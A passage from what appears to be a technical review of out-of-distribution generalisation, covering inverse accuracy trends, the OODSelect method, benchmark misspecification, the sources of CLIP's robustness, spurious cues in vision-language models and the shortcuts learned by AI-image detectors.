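They also showed how easily a study can miss this. When they plotted all ten networks on one chart, using only the ordinary classifiers with the longest training, the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. Many studies also keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, which excludes models with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

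Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets and found inverse trends on four. On one of these, a language model sorted research abstracts from a later period into 172 subjects. On another, Waterbirds, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the worst group. Some of these comparisons included methods such as resampling, which gives up some ID accuracy by design. The results show that inverse trends occur on real data, but Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often.

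They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. With a mild shift, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data rise together. With larger shifts the two become unrelated or inversely related, and with extreme ones every model fails. They call this ordering informal. They also cite Kaplun and colleagues, who had earlier identified a set of CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which better classifiers do worse. A benchmark with a positive trend overall might contain many such images.

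### Searching for the images

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a way to look for them, called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, varying their design, pretraining and settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data, and record which OOD examples it classifies correctly.
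3. Choose a subset size S, and search for S examples on which the models' OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with their ID accuracy.
4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the search gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

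corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term penalises weights that don't add up to S.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the cut-off that Salaudeen and colleagues use for a negative trend. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranking of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

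| OOD test data | Models | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest negative subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
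| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models were trained on four public collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and tested on images from a fifth. In Salaudeen and colleagues' main chart, the correlation is 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, while in their detailed results it is 0.85 and −0.46. The discrepancy matters little, because the correlation is −0.99 on a smaller subset of 30,000 images. For the wildlife photographs, the correlation is −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images (16%).

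The wildlife models were trained on pictures from three camera locations and tested on pictures from a fourth. In the examples that Salaudeen and colleagues show, the subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, resemble the training data. This would be consistent with the models having come to depend on daylight.

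The chosen X-rays differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices are visible, and in some diagnoses. The frequency of a category of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, rises from 61% in the full set to 68% in the chosen X-rays. These differences are statistically significant, but they don't show which cue misled the models.

Describing the other subsets automatically worked less well. A set of language and vision models generated plausible descriptions for the wildlife pictures, namely frost, motion blur and glare, but generated "x-ray or radiographic" for the VLCS photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen and colleagues concluded that this approach was not yet reliable.

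### Would any chosen subset show a negative trend?

The negative trends that OODSelect finds could be a product of its search. Among 70,000 images, there will be some that a few weak models got right and some strong models got wrong, both by chance. Selecting those images could produce a meaningless negative correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% to measure the correlations in the table. These separate test models are the best evidence that the correlations are not an accident of the models used to choose the images, because such an accident would not recur in other models. Independently selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict.

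But the test models were not very independent of the others. A ResNet-50 in one group and a ResNet-152 in another have similar designs and may share their pretraining, so they may make the same mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each family of designs kept within one group. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the paper's conclusions. They illustrate this with the chest X-rays, which had shown the strongest negative trends in the original test.

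Random subsets, used as one control, kept the positive correlation of the full set (for instance, 0.84 on 55,000 random X-rays), so using fewer images doesn't reverse the trend. The other control used the images that the most models misclassified, to check whether OODSelect was merely selecting hard or badly labelled ones. For small subsets of these images, the correlation was usually close to zero, as expected if nearly every model failed on nearly every image. But on the 5,000 most misclassified X-rays it was −0.40, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's 5,000.

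These checks make it very unlikely that the search produced the X-ray result by chance. Several doubts remain about what the result means and about the other datasets.

Using rank correlations changes the conclusions for some datasets, although Salaudeen and colleagues report that it doesn't. On the sketches and the fifth hospital's slides, the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. On the 1,000 wildlife images it is only −0.22, compared with −0.77 for the ordinary correlation. A minority of unusual models may account for much of the trend in these cases. At the fifth hospital, the control gives a more negative rank correlation than the method, with −0.74 on the 2,500 most misclassified images and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose, so hard images and misleading ones are not clearly separate there.

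A correlation also measures only how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. Even with a correlation of −0.99, the best models could do one point worse than the weakest ones on these images or thirty points worse, a difference that would matter a lot to a hospital.

Wrong labels could produce a negative trend that also appears in any new set of models. In a two-class task, a model that is right 60% of the time matches a wrong label 40% of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time matches it 10% of the time. The better model therefore scores worse on mislabelled images without using any shortcut.

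Another experiment counts against wrong labels as the main explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models on the image datasets without training them on the task. On the chosen images, these models' accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every dataset. If most of the labels had been wrong, the better ones should have scored worse too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to shortcuts, because neither set of images is ID for a model trained on neither, and some of the models may have had both in their training data.

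Different labelling rules are harder to exclude as a cause, because the five X-ray collections had different guidelines for annotators. If a model has learned the rules of the first four especially well, its predictions on borderline images will differ from the fifth collection's labels more often than those of a general model, which has learned neither set of rules. The worse results would then come from concept shift rather than a shortcut.

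Unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't seem to explain the subsets. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images that looked least like the training data, according to CLIP's features, the correlations were often positive. The link between a feature and the label apparently matters as well, but OODSelect doesn't identify the feature. The experiments show that the correlation can be positive on average even when the better models do worse on a large group of images, and shortcuts are a plausible cause. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which is suitably more cautious than the "is often" in another version.

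### When a benchmark can expose a shortcut

Some benchmarks may show a positive trend because shortcuts learned in training still work on the OOD data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that this is true of most popular benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the OOD data. Such a benchmark can't test whether a model avoids shortcuts.

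An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a condition for a useful test. The spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. When this condition holds, ID and OOD accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation.

An invented example shows what "weak enough" means. Every X-ray gives a core score and a spurious score. In training, both average 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with independent bell-curve noise of width 1. In the new hospital the core score behaves the same, but the spurious score averages m for ill patients and −m for healthy ones. A model that adds the spurious score with weight w has accuracy

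Φ( (1 + w·m) / √(1 + w²) )

With w = 0, the model ignores the shortcut and is right 84% of the time at both hospitals. With w = 1, it is right 92% of the time in training. This is its accuracy at the new hospital:

| Average spurious score in ill patients, m | Accuracy with w = 1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92 |
| 0.5 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50 |

When the shortcut loses half its strength, the model that uses it has an OOD gap of 6 points but still beats the model that ignores it. The ranking changes only when m falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A benchmark can therefore show a large OOD gap and still rank models that use shortcuts above models that don't.

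Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most had a strong positive trend, so they fail the condition. Coloured MNIST clearly meets it, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the strong shift of a simple cue in Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds from the subtler shifts in DomainBed.

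Each of those three datasets is either artificial or depends on measuring performance on the worst group. For more natural tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events that abruptly changed the data, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI illustrates the need for such tests with the chest-tube shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

The argument could explain why empirical risk minimisation (ERM) did well in DomainBed, since a method that suppresses shortcuts has little to gain where shortcuts still help. But a positive trend is an imperfect sign of a misspecified benchmark, because it also depends on the models tested. For example, on tumour slides from an unseen hospital, Miller and colleagues found a wide scatter, Teney and colleagues found declining trends, and the OODSelect study found a correlation of 0.80 at the fifth hospital. The absence of a trend is also weak evidence,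 since it can result from underspecification or from a shift so severe that every model fails.

The OODSelect results also suggest that some benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, but only in part of the data, so the average doesn't show them. Whether that makes a benchmark misspecified depends on its purpose. Some researchers argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in the new data as a whole. This is reasonable for someone who needs the highest average accuracy, but a model that relies on such a correlation could still make more errors on patients in a group where it fails.

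### When two sources exchange their label rates

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built tests that reverse the spurious correlation. They studied provenance shift, a change in how strongly the source of a text predicts its label. For example, a clinic may at first supply notes mostly from patients with a known drug problem and later supply notes from all its patients. A model that had learned to associate the clinic's writing style with drug problems would then report too many of them.

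The three main tasks were to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predict deaths from hospital records and detect hate speech. Each dataset combined texts from two sources. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label, and in the OOD test these rates were swapped. Each source supplied half of the texts in both, so half of all the texts were positive. A rule that used only the source would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the OOD test.

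With ERM, worst-group accuracy on the OOD test was 83% for drug abuse, 37% for deaths and 51% for hate speech. ID accuracy was high from early in training, while OOD accuracy rose slowly or fell. Even using the OOD labels to choose the best stopping point did not close the gap.

ID accuracy didn't predict OOD accuracy across five runs that differed only in their random seed. This agrees with the claim that a positive trend disappears when the spurious correlation reverses, but supports it only weakly, because so few runs of such similar models were unlikely to reveal a trend in either direction. The runs also didn't show an inverse trend like the one on the tumour slides.

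The strength of the link between source and label was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues varied it from a tenfold difference in one direction to a tenfold difference in the other, and it accounted for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three tasks. This is partly arithmetic, because a model's accuracy on one source is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative texts, weighted by how common each is, and the experiment changes only those weights. The relation could still help a hospital estimate how much accuracy it would lose from a given change, though it would need some new labels to know how far the rates had moved.

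These tests also allow a check on the misspecification argument. If methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) failed to beat ERM in DomainBed only because the benchmarks lacked harmful shifts, they should do clearly better here. They mostly didn't:

| Training method | Mean worst-group accuracy in the OOD test (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57 |
| IRM | 59 |
| CORAL | 58 |
| DANN | 57 |
| Group DRO | 57 |
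| ERM with extra copies of the rarer combinations | 64 |
| ERM after discarding texts from the commoner combinations | 65 |

Tan and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and different settings might have helped some methods. Still, misspecified benchmarks probably don't fully explain why these methods rarely beat ERM. Resampling worked better because it removed the link between source and label before training. But it requires knowing the source of every training text, and with hundreds of sources or patient characteristics instead of two, the rarest combination would limit how much data remained.

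## CLIP: training on images from the whole web

Developers can train on so many sources that few new images are of an unfamiliar kind, instead of balancing a few known sources as Tan and colleagues did. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and released in 2021. It lost far less accuracy on new datasets than ImageNet-trained networks did. Researchers then disagreed about whether CLIP could generalise to new domains or had already seen those domains in training. For drawings and paintings, most of the improvement came from having seen such images in training.

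### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI's 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, describes the training task as finding the caption that came with a given image among 32,768 randomly chosen ones.

Write uᵢ for the numbers of image i and vⱼ for those of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The score of the pair is sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ·vⱼ)/τ, where τ is a small positive number. The loss for image i is

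−ln( e^(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A model that guesses at random among 32,768 captions has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of true pairs relative to false ones. A second loss does the same for picking the right image for each caption. Losses like these are called contrastive.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption scores highest against the image. For example, if u·v is 0.30 for the dog caption and 0.25 for the cat caption, and τ is 0.01, the scores are 30 and 25, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. This method is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training images for the task.

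### How much of the gap CLIP closed

OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, and closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet and other test sets. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP models with ImageNet-trained networks of the same design. These are the results for one design, ResNet-101:

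| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-R: art and other renditions, 200 classes | 37.7 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| ObjectNet: objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| Youtube-BB: video frames | 53.1 | 61.8 |
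| ImageNet-Vid: video frames | 62.8 | 71.3 |

On average, the ImageNet-trained network scored 36 points lower on the seven other test sets than on ImageNet, and CLIP scored 9 points lower. This comparison is rough, because some of the sets have fewer classes and CLIP's ImageNet score was lower to begin with. ImageNet-A also favours CLIP, since its makers chose pictures that an ImageNet-trained network had misclassified. But CLIP was more accurate than the ImageNet-trained network on every set except ImageNetV2. Even there, CLIP had positive effective robustness, because it scored 56% and the line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts about 50% for a model with its ImageNet accuracy.

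OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat" by optimizing for one benchmark. To test this, it trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. What the classifier learned from the labels was evidently specific to ImageNet, and may have included the labelling habits that Volkov and colleagues found in a network trained on that dataset.

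CLIP did worse than ImageNet-trained networks on some kinds of shift. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 11.8% on artificially distorted images and deliberate attacks. CLIP was especially easy to mislead by writing the name of a wrong class on the picture. It may have learned to rely on written words because the words in a web image often match its caption. OpenAI reported that CLIP also generalised poorly to images its training data did not cover, and got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right.

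### Testing one factor at a time

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used to classify images, and the contrastive loss.

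Miller and colleagues' results had already largely ruled out size, because more data from the same source only moves a model along the line.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some networks on these captions with CLIP's method and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both groups lay close to the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so this compares weak models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

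The contrastive loss didn't help by itself either. Networks trained on ImageNet's images with three other contrastive or similar methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred ways of wording the captions at test time. Some raised effective robustness, but by no more than mixing in random guesses would have, a loophole that Miller and colleagues had pointed out.

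Changing the training images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC, without their captions. They then labelled 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network to predict those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million photographs with their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

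Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was almost the only cause. If they are right, captions help indirectly, by letting researchers use a huge variety of images without paying anyone to label them. The second network still got its labels from captions, but this doesn't weaken the argument much, because it did so without any language model.

Their experiments couldn't show which property of the training distribution mattered. A network trained on a wide variety of photographs might learn features that also work on sketches. Or the web images might include many sketches, in which case ImageNet-Sketch is not an out-of-distribution (OOD) test for CLIP.

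### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test images that CLIP might have been trained on. They searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

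That correlation could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a near match. So they removed the similar images and trained new models. They first cut LAION to 200 million images by dropping redundant ones, and added ImageNet's training set. The rest of the procedure was:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the features of a trained CLIP model.
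2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

The pruning removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, so that no remaining LAION image was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image. A model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. It scored 68.3% on ImageNet. At that score, the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14% on the sketches, so the new model was still about 31 points above the line. On ImageNet-R, the same kind of pruning lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

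The experiment shows that near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues claimed no more than that, and pointed out that if the test image was a sketch of a dog, their method removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. A model might still learn to recognize a sketched dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

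### Removing a whole domain

Removing all the sketches requires a way to recognise them among 200 million images. Much of the same group later built one for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to know how much of CLIP's success came from domain contamination, which occurs when the training data includes other examples from the domain that a test is meant to hold out. This can happen even when the training set contains no duplicates of the test images.

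An annotator sorted 19,000 random LAION images into three groups, mainly by texture. Images that preserved fine surface detail counted as photographs, even if they had been edited or watermarked. Images with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. The third group held ambiguous cases such as collages, tattoos on a visible arm, and pictures of text. Two more people labelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

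They then used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. They set the photograph classifier's cut-off so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were photographs, but at that cut-off it missed more than half of the photographs. The classifiers selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from LAION, leaving about 127 million images in neither set.

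The standard test sets also mixed photographs and renditions. A sample of 1,000 pictures from DomainNet's paintings contained 101 photographs, and a sample of its "real" images contained 111 renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore used the classifiers to clean the test sets too. They trained CLIP models from scratch on several sets of 57 million images each. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

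| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

The photograph-only model was slightly more accurate than the random-sample model on photographs, but less than half as accurate on renditions. It scored 22.0% on the uncleaned tests, probably in part because some of the "renditions" in them were photographs.

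Unlike the photograph-only set, the random sample contained both renditions and ambiguous images. The model in the third row, trained only on clear photographs and clear renditions, did as well on renditions as the random-sample model. Clear renditions are therefore enough to produce the whole improvement, although ambiguous images may have contributed in the random sample.

These results also explain the earlier study, in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned a training set in 2023 against six test sets together. Using their new classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the pruned set still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. About 12 million of the 16 million clear renditions remained. In the 57-million-image experiment, a similar number, 13 million, more than doubled accuracy on the rendition tests.

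The two studies and Fang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with one another. CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution, and near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of it. CLIP is robust to renditions mainly because that distribution contains many other renditions.

On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the photograph-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples, and all of them lay above the ImageNet line. Renditions in the training data therefore don't explain this advantage. It may come from the greater variety of photographs on the web, or the web may contain many photographs like those in ObjectNet, with objects at odd angles. Nobody has separated these two possibilities, and doing so would be hard because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted in 2023, it isn't clear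 that a collection such as ImageNet-A forms a domain that one could remove from the training data.

### How far photographs help with drawings

The model trained only on photographs scores 17.8%, far above chance, which is below 1% on tests with 200 or more classes. Some of what a network learns from photographs evidently carries over to drawings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured this by adding renditions to photograph collections of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so photographs supply features that a moderate number of renditions can make useful. But a few renditions raised accuracy more than a much larger number of additional photographs did, so photographs are a very inefficient replacement for renditions. Renditions also improved accuracy on photographs a little, with quickly diminishing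 returns.

They also varied the mix while keeping the total constant, to find the best overall accuracy across both domains. In the text, they recommend between one and three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives between one and three renditions per photograph. Equal numbers fall within both ranges, and the best mix was similar at every dataset size they tried.

One reason for the poor transfer could be a preference for texture, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention as a known source of such gaps. In photographs, fur and feathers identify an animal about as well as its outline does, so training only on photographs does little to favor outlines over texture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly follows texture when the two conflict, and a line drawing doesn't have the texture of fur. If so, renditions in the training data help for the same reason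 as the waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, because they are examples on which the easy cue fails. The experiments are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, and the photograph-only model may instead never have learned how artists draw things.

The study's main limitation is scale. Its CLIP models all used one design, ViT-B/32, and trained on at most 57 million images, while OpenAI used 400 million. The photograph-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as the random-sample models on most rendition tests, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images. That makes a sudden improvement at 400 million unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out for much larger networks and datasets.

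Another limit is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects shown in the training sets. If LAION contains some objects mostly as drawings, removing the drawings also removed most examples of those objects. The similar scores on photographs suggest this effect was not large. The classifier probably also missed a few renditions, but these would have raised the photograph-only model's scores on drawings.

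### Newer models and objects that captions leave out

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Their developers usually keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't remove a domain and retrain, or even check whether a test image comes from a domain the model has seen.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to get round this by defining OOD in terms of what training is likely to have taught a model badly. They count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture, or if it appears in an unusual form. To find such objects, they used a property of contrastive training. If training succeeds perfectly, the score of image x and caption c equals, apart from a constant that depends only on the image,

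ln( p(x,c) / (p(x)·p(c)) )

This compares how often the image and the caption occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a bench. If captions for a certain kind of picture mention a bench one time in ten, the value for those pictures is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the picture shows a wedding party in front of a bench, and captions for such pictures mention a bench only one time in 1,000, the value is 0, even though the bench is visible.

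Lin and colleagues used several contrastive models to find image-object pairs with suspicious scores, and people checked the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. The hard part contains the 18,000 that all the contrastive models flagged, and the easier part contains the 22,000 that only some flagged. All ten vision-language models tested did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones, even though the kinds of objects were common.

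This is good evidence that common objects can still be hard to recognise in unusual contexts or forms, but weaker evidence about distribution shift. Lin and colleagues selected the items because contrastive models scored them poorly, so other models trained on similar captioned images would probably find them hard too. A small or half-hidden object could also be difficult for any model, whatever it was trained on.

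### Misleading cues in newer models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations instead. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one type of case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

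For each case, they had an image generator make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Comparing the two sets of pictures is the strongest part of the design because it tests whether changing the cue changes the models' answers. It is not a perfect control, since the generated pictures may also differ in other ways.

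The table shows some of the results for the 15 models they tested. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original pictures with the cue (%) | Generated pictures with the cue (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
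| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original pictures, so the cues pulled them towards particular wrong answers. These scores exaggerate the problem because the questions were chosen from GPT-4o's mistakes. The generated pictures give a fairer comparison, although the selection of the 124 cases affects them too. That selection didn't use o3, which still scored 35 points lower on the generated pictures than on ordinary questions. The scores don't measure how often such cues appear in everyday use, since only 124 cases remained from 55,911 questions.

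Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to first describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on original pictures with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They suggest that the model learned a general habit of using the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong in all of those training pictures, so the model could also have learned to avoid obvious answers. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, which fits either explanation. The test set also had only about 25 cues.

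The models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models may well no longer rely on the umbrella. A fair test would need new cases drawn from their mistakes, because a model can do better on these 124 cues and still rely on others.

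## Detectors of AI-made images and of network attacks

A detector of AI-made images has to recognise the output of generators released after its training, and a detector of network attacks has to work on networks and attacks missing from its training data. Both kinds of detector often score close to 100% on data from the same source as their training data and close to chance on other datasets. Part of this drop comes from quirks in how researchers assembled the training data, and better data can remove it. Another part comes from new generators and new attacks, which no earlier dataset could have contained.

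### A detector that fell from 100% to 47%

Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, reviewed seven papers on detecting AI-made images and reproduced one of the methods. The review cites two comparisons in which the accuracy of DIRE, a 2023 detector, fell from 100% to 47% and from 99% to 50%. These comparisons come from two other papers and measure different things.

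DIRE uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model reconstructs an image, and a classifier then evaluates the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Diffusion models reproduce generated images more closely than photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake.

*Ivy-Fake* (2025) reports the fall from 99% to 50%, repeating earlier results on GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The detector DIRE classified 99.9% of images correctly when the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 50% to 51% when they came from ADM, VQDM or BigGAN. About half the images in each part of the benchmark are real, so guessing would score about 50%.

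The 47% is harder to interpret. In *FIRE*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained DIRE on photographs and ADM images, and it averaged 99.7% on the dataset that DIRE's makers had released, even though most of the generators there were new to it. After further training on images from a newer generator, it scored between 47% and 54% on images from five newer ones. They attribute these low scores to unseen generators, but DIRE scored only 53.9% on DALL-E 3 images even after further training on DALL-E 3 images, so something besides poor transfer must have gone wrong.

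Qi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, give clearer evidence that DIRE depends on the generator. They trained a separate version on each of 11 generators. Every version scored at least 99.8% on its own generator but averaged only 64% to 75% over all 11. The version trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 99.9% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 51% on DDPM, an older design. Qi and colleagues' own method did better than DIRE for nine of the 11 training generators, with averages from 62% to 91%.

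Duan's experiments suggest that a detector can miss images from a new generator because it has learned to look only for the traces that one generator leaves. Many generators end with a decoder, a network that turns a compact code into pixels and leaves faint traces in the fine detail. The method that Duan reproduced trains a classifier to tell photographs from copies that have passed through a generator's encoder and decoder. Each copy has the same subject as the original, so the classifier has to use the traces. When Duan trained it with the decoder of the generator FLUX, it detected 98.3% of FLUX images but only 0.1% of images from another generator, SDXL. It still labeled at least 99% of real images as real, because it had learned to give that label to any image without the FLUX decoder's traces.

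Other detectors also fail mainly by missing fakes. *Ivy-Fake* includes results on Chameleon, a collection of realistic images from online art communities. A detector called NPR labeled every real image there as real and caught 2.4% of the fakes. Its overall accuracy was still 58%, because more than half of the images are real.

### File format as a cue

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that GenImage's photographs are JPEG files and its generated images are PNG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves traces in the image, while PNG keeps every pixel. File format therefore predicts the label perfectly, much as the hospital predicted the diagnosis in some of the COVID-19 datasets. They found similar differences in five other datasets.

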